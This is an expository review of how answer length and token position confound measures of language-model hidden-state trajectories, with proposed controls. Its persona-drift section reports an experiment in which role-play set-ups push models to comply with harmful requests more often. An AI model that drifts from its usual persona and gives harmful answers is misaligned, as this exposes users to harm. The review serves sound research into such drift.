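A path's length is the sum of the distances between consecutive points, and its net displacement is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last. Directness is net displacement divided by path length. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a length of 7 and a net displacement of 5, so its directness is 0.71. Directness ranges from 0, for a path that ends where it began, to 1, for a straight path.

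A high-dimensional random walk of N steps of length 1 ends about √N from its start. Its path length is N, which gives

directness ≈ √N / N = 1/√N

Now suppose every hidden state is the same fixed point plus independent noise. Any two points are then about the same distance a apart, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the text. The path length is N · a and the net displacement is a, so

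directness ≈ a / (N · a) = 1/N

| Path | N = 100 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise around a fixed point | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The longer random walk looks half as direct as the shorter one, although the same process produced both. Real trajectories from token to token are probably closer to the noise case.

A small steady drift makes directness fall more slowly as a text gets longer. If noise puts any two points a distance of 1 apart and each step also moves the average by 0.01 in the same direction, directness is about 0.014 for 100 steps and 0.010 for 400. Without the drift, it would fall to a quarter of its value over the same range. A position signal far too weak to notice between neighbouring tokens could therefore largely determine the directness of a long text.

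### Harder problems and longer solutions

Ecologists have long known that longer animal tracks look less direct. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) applied this point to language models, which tend to write longer solutions to harder problems. They used 500 problems from each of three areas: competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which involves deciding whether any assignment of true and false values can meet a set of conditions.

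They estimated each problem's difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 32 language models. In a Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The estimates agreed moderately with existing labels, with rank correlations of 0.55 for programming ratings, 0.42 for mathematics levels and 0.56 for the number of conditions in a satisfiability problem.

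The team then compared six models trained for reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model solved every problem five times. The team saved hidden states at every tenth token and at five layers, and measured directness only over the working that precedes the final answer. For each model and layer, they fitted

directness = b₀ + b₁ · log(length) + residual

and correlated the residuals with difficulty. A positive correlation means that harder problems have more direct paths than their length would predict.

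In the raw data, harder problems had less direct paths. For the reasoning models on code, the median rank correlation was −0.73. After the correction it was +0.41, and all six models were positive. The corrected medians for all three domains were:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe this as a reversal in all three domains, but in mathematics the correction mostly removes the relationship and leaves the baselines slightly negative. In satisfiability, the two kinds of model hardly differ. Only the code results are good evidence that training for reasoning changes how directness relates to difficulty.

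The code result holds up in some other respects. It appeared at all five layers and was already present in the first tenth of the solution. It was stronger among correct solutions (+0.40) than among incorrect ones (+0.10).

### When the correction misleads

A straight line in log length is one possible correction, but it fits neither baseline exactly. Suppose a model solves 10 easy problems in 100 steps each, 45 medium ones in 400 and 45 hard ones in 1,600, and every path is a random walk. Directness is then 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The fitted line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so the average residuals are +0.012 for easy problems, −0.005 for medium ones and +0.003 for hard ones. The residuals have a rank correlation of +0.34 with difficulty, even though difficulty affects only length. The correlation is also +0.34 if the paths are noise around a fixed point.

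Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives: regressing directness on 1/√N, regressing log directness on log length, and comparing problems within groups of similar length. The corrected correlations from the 1/√N version ranked in nearly the same order as the originals (a rank correlation of 0.96). Those from the log-log version had almost no relation to the originals (−0.003), and those from the length-matched groups tended to rank in the opposite order (−0.62).

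This is a serious weakness because the log-log regression is the only one of the three that fits both baselines exactly. Any power of N becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, whereas the 1/√N regression fits a random walk but not noise around a fixed point. According to the paper, the gap between reasoning models and baselines on code remains under all four methods and varies only in size, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement of −0.62. One diagnostic does count against a simple artefact like the one in the example. Such an artefact would make the residuals correlate with length as strongly as with difficulty, but the paper found little correlation between length and the directness residuals on code.

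Correcting for length could remove a real effect of difficulty, even with the right formula. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, so difficulty acts partly through length. If a hard problem makes a model try three approaches and return to the start after each, that behaviour makes the solution longer and the path less direct. Removing everything that length predicts would then remove much of the change the researcher wanted to measure.

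The correction can also create a positive correlation between difficulty and directness through selection. Suppose each unit of difficulty and each detour add 100 tokens to a solution. A problem of difficulty 2 with six detours and one of difficulty 6 with two detours both take 800 tokens. At equal length, the harder problem has fewer detours and so a more direct path, even if difficulty has no effect on detours across the whole set. Matching texts by length has the same flaw, since an easy problem that took 800 tokens probably had many detours.

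Labels for the text could help test this explanation. Three language models labelled each sentence of the code solutions. Changes of strategy statistically accounted for at least 71% of the link between difficulty and corrected directness in the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The percentage alone doesn't show whether changes of strategy go with more direct paths or whether harder problems involve fewer changes of strategy than easy problems of equal length.

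The corrected value is also sensitive to small errors because it can be a small difference between two large numbers. For ordinary linear correlations it equals

(r₁ − r₂ · r₃) / √(1 − r₃²)

where r₁ is the correlation of difficulty with directness, r₂ that of difficulty with log length, and r₃ that of log length with directness. With r₂ = 0.8 and r₃ = −0.9, a raw correlation of −0.6 becomes +0.28, while a raw correlation of −0.8 becomes −0.18. A sign change after correction is therefore less dramatic than it sounds.

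Measuring directness over the same number of tokens in every solution, such as the first 500, avoids the need for a formula, but it would exclude very short solutions and miss whatever happens later. Gjølbye and colleagues instead used the first tenth of each solution, which does not hold length constant because a tenth of a long solution is longer than a tenth of a short one.

### Curvature and dimension

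Curvature seems less sensitive to length because each value depends on only a few neighbouring points. Gjølbye and colleagues used Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points, and measured its standard deviation along each path. After they corrected for length, harder code problems had less variable curvature in the reasoning models (a median correlation of −0.52) but not in the baselines (−0.02). For satisfiability problems, both medians were −0.07.

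They consider this measure more stable than directness. But the median for reasoning models on code ranged from about −0.5 to −0.02 depending on which of the four corrections was used. After the main correction, the residuals still tended to fall as length rose. Harder problems have longer solutions, so some of the −0.52 may still be due to length.

Curvature also depends on scale. Doubling every distance along a path halves its curvature, although its shape stays the same. If a text's neighbouring hidden states are far apart, perhaps because common and rare tokens alternate, its path will have lower curvature than a path with the same shape and smaller steps.

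Estimates of dimension change with length because longer texts have more points. For independent noise in many dimensions, the number of principal components that explain 90% of the variance is about 0.9 times the number of steps, so it is 90 at 100 steps and 360 at 400. For a high-dimensional random walk, it is only six at either length. In the reasoning models on code, the number of components had a median correlation of +0.65 with difficulty, which fell to +0.18 after correction for length. On satisfiability problems, the correlation fell from +0.58 to 0.

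Gjølbye and colleagues also tried TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. On code, the estimate's median correlation with difficulty went from −0.41 to +0.03. Longer texts repeat more phrases, and near-duplicates lower the estimate, which could explain why it moves in the opposite direction to the PCA measure.

### Correct and incorrect answers

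*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) found that correct solutions make more "progress" and bend less than incorrect ones. It defines progress as net displacement divided by the number of tokens. This equals directness multiplied by the average step size, so progress has the same two baselines as directness. If incorrect solutions are four times as long as correct ones, their progress will be half as large for random walks and a quarter as large for noise around a fixed point, even when nothing else differs.

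The study does contain evidence that correct and incorrect solutions can differ even at equal length. Displacement grew roughly as T^0.82 in correct solutions of T tokens, which Jiang and colleagues liken to directed movement, and as T^0.53 in incorrect ones, which they liken to a random walk. But these exponents mean that progress still depends on length within each group. When a solution becomes four times as long, its progress falls by about 22% if it is correct and 48% if it is incorrect.

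Jiang and colleagues measure progress and curvature along eight directions, using labelled examples to favour those in which correct solutions take relatively large steps. Larger steps raise progress and also lower curvature, because the curvature formula divides by step size. High progress and low curvature could therefore partly reflect the same difference in step size. The choice of directions isn't the main source of the result, however, since dropping it reduced a score for predicting correctness only from 0.83 to 0.81 on school mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.62 on graduate-level science. Combining the two measures also predicted correctness better than either alone.

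They tested the effect of length by dividing problems into three groups by number of reasoning steps, and the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. But a four-step solution can have 200 tokens or 2,000, so the incorrect solutions in each group may still be longer than the correct ones. They did not include token count among the predictors they compared.

Furuya and Tanimura both tested Llama 3.1 8B in their papers. The table shows the ROC-AUC for predicting correctness from the two geometric measures and from token count alone. The token-count prediction assumes that shorter solutions are more often right.

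| Problems | Progress and curvature | Token count alone |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The papers used different prompts and samples of problems, so small differences between their results mean little. Length could easily explain the result on competition mathematics, but it is a poor explanation for the result on science, where token count predicts almost nothing.

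Furuya and Tanimura's measure is the average distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, weighted towards the layers that change each token's vector most. Because it is an average, it doesn't automatically shrink in longer texts, but in several tests it still predicted correctness no better than token count. For Qwen3-4B, the measure scored 0.69 and token count 0.71 on competition mathematics, and 0.84 and 0.83 on school mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B on graduate-level science, token count did much better, scoring 0.77 against 0.60.

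They then grouped Qwen3-4B's competition solutions by length, and their measure still predicted correctness within the groups. This is better evidence than the result from grouping by reasoning steps, but it covers one model and one benchmark, and lengths still vary within each group.

*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found no such difference in COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons through a series of hidden vectors instead of words. The path's directness and the total angle it turned were much the same for correct and incorrect answers. COCONUT normally uses a fixed number of these vectors, so length may have hardly differed between the two groups. But this form of reasoning is unusual, so the result may not carry over to written solutions.

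### Small and large models

Anderson compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on law, science, code and mathematics, and concluded that scale reorganises legal reasoning. Part of the evidence is the ratio between a global and a local dimension, each defined as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The global dimension is measured on the last prompt token across all problems, and the local dimension on the tokens within one answer. For law, the ratio fell from 9.82 in the small model to 0.98 in the large one, which Anderson interprets as the untangling of a folded surface.

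Dividing the global dimension by the ratio implies that the local dimension for law rose from about 51 to about 280, while the global dimension fell from 501 to 274. Most of the change in the ratio therefore comes from individual answers spreading over more dimensions. Longer answers would have that effect, and the paper reports no control for length. The implied local dimension is also about 51 in four of the eight combinations of model and subject, which looks more like a limit in the calculation than a property of the answers.

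Answer length can't explain the fall in the global dimension, because that dimension is measured before the answer begins. The number of problems can affect it, though. The code benchmark has only 164 problems, and 164 points can span at most 163 dimensions, which may partly explain why code appeared the most compact subject, with global dimensions of 115 and 92.

Length may also affect Anderson's measure of alignment, which compares the direction from the first hidden state to the last across answers. For law, alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, so a short answer would end with an end-of-text marker, while a long one would be cut off in the middle of a sentence. If the large model finished more of its legal answers, more of its paths would end at the same kind of token, and alignment would rise even if the reasoning were the same. Comparing only finished answers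 would test this.

Anderson's other main result doesn't depend on length. The average cosine between successive steps was between −0.40 and −0.42 in every subject and in both models, which Anderson attributes to opposing effects of attention and feed-forward layers. Noise around a fixed point produces a similar value. If the noise at three consecutive tokens is e₁, e₂ and e₃, the steps are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. Because e₂ appears in both with opposite signs, their cosine averages about −0.5. If a random walk supplies 20% of the squared step length and noise the rest, the average is −0.4. The negative cosine may therefore arise mostly because each hidden state belongs to a different token.

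*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) applies a similar measure to multi-turn conversations and tasks, using one update per turn. In all six comparisons, reversals were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the average scores differed by 0.03 to 0.15. Under either baseline, this kind of average would be the same at any length. Length could still contribute to the difference if early turns reverse less than later ones and failed attempts run longer, so a fair comparison would use the same number of turns from each attempt.

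## Testing whether a stage or drift is more than position

Many studies of stages and drift include a control, but it often removes position along with everything else. A better test varies either position or content and holds the other fixed. This is hard for claims about step numbers, which always rise with position, and easier for claims about a kind of reasoning that can occur early or late.

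### Step number and token position

Sun and colleagues make one of the clearest claims for stages. Their linear probes each distinguish one numbered step from all the others, using the hidden states just before the "Step" markers. The probe for Step 1 was almost perfect at every layer, and the probe for Step 2 was more than 99% accurate by layer 2. For Step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58% and 77%, depending on the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. In two of the three models, the probes for Steps 3 to 5 were close to perfect in deeper layers.

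A probe could identify Step 1 from the preceding token alone, which may explain the result for that step. The prompt ends with the fixed heading "Solution:", so the token before "Step 1" is probably the same in nearly every problem, while later markers follow the end of a worked step.

Position could help a probe identify the later steps. Suppose each step takes 40 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the lengths are independent. Step 2 then starts around token 40 and Step 3 around token 80. The variation accumulates with each step, so the standard deviation of the starting point grows from 10 for Step 2 to 20 for Step 5. A simple cutoff on token count would separate Step 2 from Step 3 with 95% accuracy, Step 3 from Step 4 with 90%, and Step 4 from Step 5 with 86%. Position alone would therefore make early steps easier to identify than late ones, as they are for the real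 probes.

In this example, position alone could not produce near-perfect accuracy for the late steps. If real steps vary as much in length, the probes must use something else as well, but this extra information could be just a count of the markers so far. The model is about to write the next step's number, so it needs that count whether or not its reasoning has distinct stages.

Sun and colleagues ran no position-only baseline for step number. This baseline would train the same kind of classifier on the token count alone, with the same training and test examples. It would also make the reported accuracies easier to judge. If only one hidden state in ten comes before Step 5, a classifier that always answers "not Step 5" is 90% accurate. They weighted the two classes equally in training, which discourages this answer, but they report ordinary accuracy. Their shuffled-label control can't replace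 the baseline, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and position.

Sun and colleagues also tested the probes on answers to the same kind of problem with no required format. The best accuracies for Steps 1 to 5 were 0.93, 0.84, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.88. About 65% of these answers used "Step" markers anyway, but the probes did about as well on the rest, where the researchers identified steps by paragraph breaks, list numbers and similar boundaries. The probes therefore don't depend on the word "Step", but they could still depend on position, because the third paragraph always comes after the second.

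Sun and colleagues also use solution length to argue that the step regions reflect progress in reasoning and not absolute position in the solution. The instruction-tuned model typically wrote four steps and the base model six, yet probes trained on one usually worked on the other. But Step 3 is third from the start in both models, whether it completes a three-step solution or falls less than halfway through a seven-step one. Good transfer therefore suggests that the number of steps still to come matters little, which fits a running count better than progress towards an answer.

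To separate step number from position, a researcher could ask the model for both brief and wordy solutions. Step 4 of a brief solution might then start at the same token position as Step 2 of a wordy one, and a probe that relied on position would confuse them. To separate the count from the reasoning, the researcher could also ask the model to restate the problem in three numbered steps before it starts to calculate. If the probe labels the first calculation "Step 4", it is probably tracking the count rather than the reasoning.

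Sun and colleagues controlled for solution length when they predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The number of steps alone gave an ROC-AUC of 0.649, and features from the hidden states gave 0.852. When they resampled the solutions to balance length, the hidden-state features still scored 0.847. Length therefore explains little of the prediction, at least on the problems used for training. On free-form answers the score fell to 0.60, so the predictor seems to depend on the format. The length-balanced test concerns only correctness, so it can't show whether the regions for Steps 1 to 5 reflect position.

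### Position-only baselines and position bands

Position is easier to separate from content when the same kind of content occurs at many points in a text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* studies eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. A solution can include deductions both early and late.

For Qwen3-8B, the classifiers based on position, words and hidden states had ROC-AUC scores of 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. For Gemma 4 31B, the scores were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. The position classifier scores well above chance because some operations usually occur in a particular place, such as extracting the given facts near the start. But the hidden-state classifier scores much higher, so if the position classifier makes full use of position, the hidden states must also contain other information about the operation.

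A position-only baseline that is too simple can underestimate how well position predicts an operation. Suppose an operation takes up exactly the middle third of every solution. A classifier whose score can only rise or only fall with position would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.5, although position identifies the operation perfectly. A classifier that learns a separate score for each of ten position intervals would avoid this problem.

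The study also tests how much the hidden-state probe itself relies on position, which the comparison doesn't show. It divides solutions into five bands by relative position and evaluates the original probes within each band, without retraining them. ROC-AUC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973. Position varies much less within a band than over a whole solution, so a probe that relied mainly on position should have done much worse.

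The bands are still wide. In a 5,000-token solution, each covers 1,000 tokens, and the last includes both late calculations and the final answer. They also match only relative position, so the same band can contain token 300 of a short solution and token 3,000 of a long one. Narrower bands that match both relative position and token count would be a stricter test, but each would contain fewer examples.

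Wording can still differ between operations when position is held fixed, so the study also tested passages that contain words typical of a different operation. The Qwen3-8B probes still scored 0.919. The study also compared occurrences of the same common tokens, such as "so", "of" and "the", and found that their hidden states in the middle layers differed according to the operation around them. The current token and its frequency can't explain this difference, because both are the same across the occurrences compared.

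### Matching and residualising position

Overthinking offers another way to separate stage from position, because a model can reach its first correct answer early in one response and late in another. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define overthinking as the reasoning that continues after the first correct solution. They ran 61 responses to maths problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ, through Qwen3-8B and used the hidden states of the 20 tokens on either side of this boundary in each response. They then trained a linear probe to classify each token as before or after the boundary, and tested it on responses it had not seen in training.

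| What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Hidden states with position regressed out | 86.4% |
| Hidden states from position-matched tokens | 86.1% |
| Position and response length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states around boundaries taken from other responses | 48.5% |
| Single words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states with wording regressed out | 84.6% |

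The position-only classifier uses each token's index, its relative position and the length of the response. Its accuracy is 50.3%, no better than guessing, mostly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the tokens. The tokens after a boundary come only 20 places later, on average, than those before it, and the boundary can fall almost anywhere. If boundaries were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, even the best rule based on token index would be about 51% accurate.

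Wang and colleagues also residualised the hidden states on the three position and length variables. They fitted the regression on the training responses only and applied it unchanged to the test responses, which prevented information from the test set from influencing the correction.

This method works only if the regression can represent the effect of position. Suppose a coordinate depends only on position and has the values 0, 3, 4 and 4 at four equally spaced points. A straight line fitted to these values leaves residuals of −0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.7. The two middle points look different from the two ends, so a probe could find a "middle phase" that is purely an effect of position. This problem is realistic because position means often change fastest near the start of a text. A curve or a separate average for each interval would fit better.

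Regressing out position can also remove a real stage. If every response entered a new stage at token 500, a flexible regression on position would fit the change, so it would be missing from the residuals. Subtracting the mean hidden state at each position would remove it too.

For the position-matched test, Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by relative position and kept equal numbers from before and after the boundary in each group. Matching doesn't assume a particular shape for the effect of position, but it can discard a lot of data. If one stage occupies tokens 1 to 500 and the next 400 to 1,000, only tokens 400 to 500 are usable. If the stages never overlap, the researcher needs texts in which the change comes at different points.

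Wang and colleagues also gave each response the boundary position from another response. Accuracy fell to 48.5%, so the probe can't separate the tokens on either side of an arbitrary point. A steady drift that made any 20 tokens distinguishable from the next 20 would have produced higher accuracy.

Wording is a more serious concern than position because solutions often end with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". Predicting from words and word pairs alone gave 63.4%, but regressing them out barely affected the hidden-state probe. Word pairs can't capture longer phrases or paraphrases, so Wang and colleagues also compared the ends of correct and incorrect solutions, which use similar language. Over the 20 tokens after each ending, the original probe's average overthinking score was 0.80 for a first correct solution and 0.36 for an incorrect one.

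They then trained a new probe to distinguish correct from incorrect endings. It had an ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only words. But only 29 of the 725 endings were incorrect, so the word-only classifier had very few examples from which to learn which words matter. Among the 11 responses that failed before they succeeded, the new probe scored 0.85. In those responses, the first incorrect ending always comes before the first correct one, so this comparison needs its own position-only baseline. Position is less likely to explain the original probe's result, because it was almost useless for the task on which Wang and colleagues trained that probe.

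### Control labels within each position

Another approach changes the labels instead of the hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* to study which parts of a written solution contain enough information to produce the answer. They copied each hidden state from a step-by-step solution into a second run of the same model, which had to answer the question directly. If the second run gave the correct answer, they labelled the hidden state "recovering".

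They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks. Hidden states early in a solution recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating position. Suppose there are equal numbers of early and late hidden states, and 60% of the early ones and 20% of the late ones recover the answer. A classifier that uses only whether a hidden state is early or late would have an ROC-AUC of 0.71.

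Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For the first, they shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position in different solutions. This kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between the labels and the hidden states. For the second, they gave each position one random label, the same in all solutions, so a probe could predict the label only by decoding the position from the hidden state. The table shows the average ROC-AUC over the 25 tasks.

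| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |

The scores for random labels show that the probes can estimate position well enough to learn part of an arbitrary pattern. Many solutions may also open with similar words, which would make early positions easy to recognise. But the probes scored more than 0.26 higher on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, and position can't account for that difference.

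The result for Qwen on a task about judging causes is a clear exception to the average. The real probe scored only 0.52, which is 0.04 higher than with shuffled labels, so there is little evidence that it learned anything.

Shuffling labels within positions breaks their link with the current token and the question, as well as with the effect the researcher wants to study. A probe that beats this control might be detecting that a question is easy, or that the current token is an intermediate result. Its success rules out position as the full explanation but doesn't show what else the probe is using.

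The method also works poorly at positions that few solutions reach. If only one solution in the data reaches token 390, that token's label has nothing to swap with and stays correct. This makes the control probe look better than it should, so the comparison tends to understate what the real probe has learned.

The same control could provide the missing test for step numbers. A researcher could shuffle the step labels among hidden states within each narrow range of token positions, then retrain the probe. Near token 100, for example, the shuffle would mix labels from solutions at Step 3 with labels from solutions at Step 4. If accuracy barely fell, position would be enough to explain the original result. A large drop would mean that the hidden states contain information about the step number beyond position, though that information might still be only a count of the markers.

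### Persona drift in different kinds of conversation

Testing for persona drift requires a comparison between conversations, not an exact boundary. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, help with writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. They repeated this for three models and three simulated users. For each turn, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the model's reply and measured how far the average lay towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis.

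The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in emotional and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

A position effect common to all texts would not produce this difference, because it would move hidden states by the same amount at the same position, whatever the subject. Position could account for the slight drift in coding conversations. Unless conversations in the two areas differ in length, something else must explain the additional drift in emotional ones.

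Lu and colleagues compare conversations by turn, not by token position. If one exchange takes 200 tokens in one area and 600 in another, the tenth turn comes around token 2,000 in the first and token 6,000 in the second. Any drift with position would then be larger by that turn in the area with longer exchanges. Correcting for this would strengthen the result if coding conversations are longer and weaken it if emotional conversations are longer. Plotting the same measurements against token count would show whether length explains the difference between areas.

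The set of conversations can also change along the curve, because each point averages only those that lasted that long. Some points may include as few as ten. If calm conversations ended early and intense ones continued, the average would move even if no single conversation drifted. Averaging only the conversations that have all 15 turns would avoid this.

Vocabulary is harder to rule out. A reply full of code has a different mix of tokens from one about grief, which could easily separate the two curves. But a constant difference in vocabulary would already separate them at the first turn and would not make them move apart afterwards. Vocabulary could produce the drift only if the language within emotional conversations changed from turn to turn. Measuring the axis only on common tokens that occur throughout, such as "the" and "and", would reduce this effect. However, strict frequency matching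 could remove part of the drift that Lu and colleagues want to measure, because a change of persona normally involves a change of vocabulary.

Lu and colleagues also tested what predicts a model's place on the axis. A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's place, but only about 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. The high figure suggests that message content matters a great deal, but messages also differ by area and by turn, and the regression doesn't control for either.

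The low figure is weaker evidence than it seems. An emotional message may produce no change when it follows another emotional message, but a large change when it follows a question about code. The latest message alone can't distinguish these cases, so it would predict change poorly even if it completely determined the reply's place on the axis. Adding the model's previous place on the axis as a predictor would test more directly whether drift carries over from turn to turn.

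One experiment links the axis to behaviour at a nearly fixed position. Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of 275 roles, then made a harmful request. Models whose first reply lay further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The first replies all come at the start of a conversation, so differences in conversation length can't explain the correlation. The role also matters, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant end but lead to different rates of harmful answers.

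### Filler of the same length

A more direct control replaces the conversation with filler of the same length. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, used this control to study behaviour in long coding sessions. They copied the context at several points in a real session and added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best. They compared the model's answer with its answer after meaningless Latin-style text that had the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.

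Another language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an AI assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. In one long session, the gap was at least 0.30 points in either direction for 17 of 23 models. In later tests on ten sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over 57 sessions was about 0.17 with the main judge, but its direction varied among the five judges that Ding and colleagues compared.

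The filler is about as long as the real session, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The real sessions did not make answers worse in general, since simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced almost no gap. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real session, so the effect seems to come from this kind of text rather than the history of a particular project. The gap was an early shift rather than a gradual drift, because it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards.

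These results concern models' answers, and their hidden states might not change in the same way. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the behavioural score by steering a model's hidden states along one candidate direction. But with a few changes, researchers could use the filler design to study hidden states.

The filler would have to match the original context in tokens, not characters. If ordinary text averages four characters per token and Latin-style filler averages three, 30,000 characters make 7,500 tokens of ordinary text but 10,000 of filler. The researcher should also put the same reply after both contexts, as Xiang did with human-written continuations, and measure the hidden states across that reply. Latin-style filler also has unusual word frequencies, so unrelated real text of the same length would be a useful second control.

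Two context lengths are enough to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. In this invented example, a higher number means the hidden states of the fixed reply are closer to the assistant end of the axis.

| Text before the fixed reply | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Emotional conversation | 4.8 | 2.7 | −2.1 |

The filler gives a change of −0.6, and the emotional conversation gives −2.1. If the filler affects the model only through its length, the additional −1.5 comes from the conversation's content. But thousands of tokens of nonsense might also push a model away from its usual persona because they are nonsense, in which case −1.5 would understate the content's effect. Comparing the filler with unrelated real text would help to detect this.

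### Choosing tests for one phase boundary

Suppose a researcher clusters the hidden states from 200 maths solutions, each 1,200 tokens long, and most solutions change cluster near token 600. The researcher claims that at that point the model switches from solving the problem to checking the answer.

The best first step is to have two readers who haven't seen the clusters mark where checking begins in the text of each solution. If every mark falls at token 600, the researcher can't use these solutions to separate checking from position, and needs new ones in which checking starts earlier or later. If the marks are spread evenly between tokens 400 and 800, the existing solutions can help separate the two.

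The researcher can then compare each mark with the point where the cluster changes in the same solution. If the clusters reflect position, that point will stay near token 600 whether checking begins at token 420 or token 780, but it will move with the marks if the clusters reflect checking. This comparison takes little compute and doesn't need a probe.

A probe can provide further evidence, but the choice of tokens matters. Over whole solutions, the rule "checking begins at token 600" misclassifies only the tokens between 600 and the true boundary, an average of 100 per solution, so it is about 92% accurate. A hidden-state probe with 94% accuracy would barely improve on that. On only the 20 tokens either side of each boundary, the best rule based on position is about 53% accurate. A probe with 80% accuracy on these tokens would be strong evidence of something beyond position, especially if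 its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researcher swapped boundaries between solutions.

The remaining explanation is wording, since checks often begin with phrases such as "Let me check" and a probe could be detecting only the phrase. To test this, the researcher could leave out the first ten tokens after each mark and compare only tokens that are common on both sides, such as "=" and "the". The researcher could also run the probe on places where the model writes "Let me check" but is looking up a condition in the problem, not checking its answer. If the probe classifies these places as checking too, it is probably responding to the phrase.

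To change position directly, the researcher could put 300 tokens of unrelated text before each problem and run the same solutions through the model again, so that every word of the solution comes 300 tokens later. If the researcher uses the original cluster centres, a boundary that depends on position should stay near token 600 of the input, now 300 tokens earlier in the solution, while a boundary that depends on checking should stay with the same words. The added text might also affect the hidden states in other ways, so the researcher should repeat the test with different texts of the same length.

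Several other controls would add little. Shuffling the tokens would destroy either kind of boundary. Subtracting position means could remove part of a real change, because checking becomes steadily more common between tokens 400 and 800. Correcting for length is unnecessary when all the solutions are equally long.

If the boundary follows the readers' marks and remains after the controls for wording, the hidden states probably distinguish solving from checking. To find out whether the model uses that distinction, the researcher would still have to move the hidden states from one cluster towards the other during generation and see whether the model starts or stops checking.
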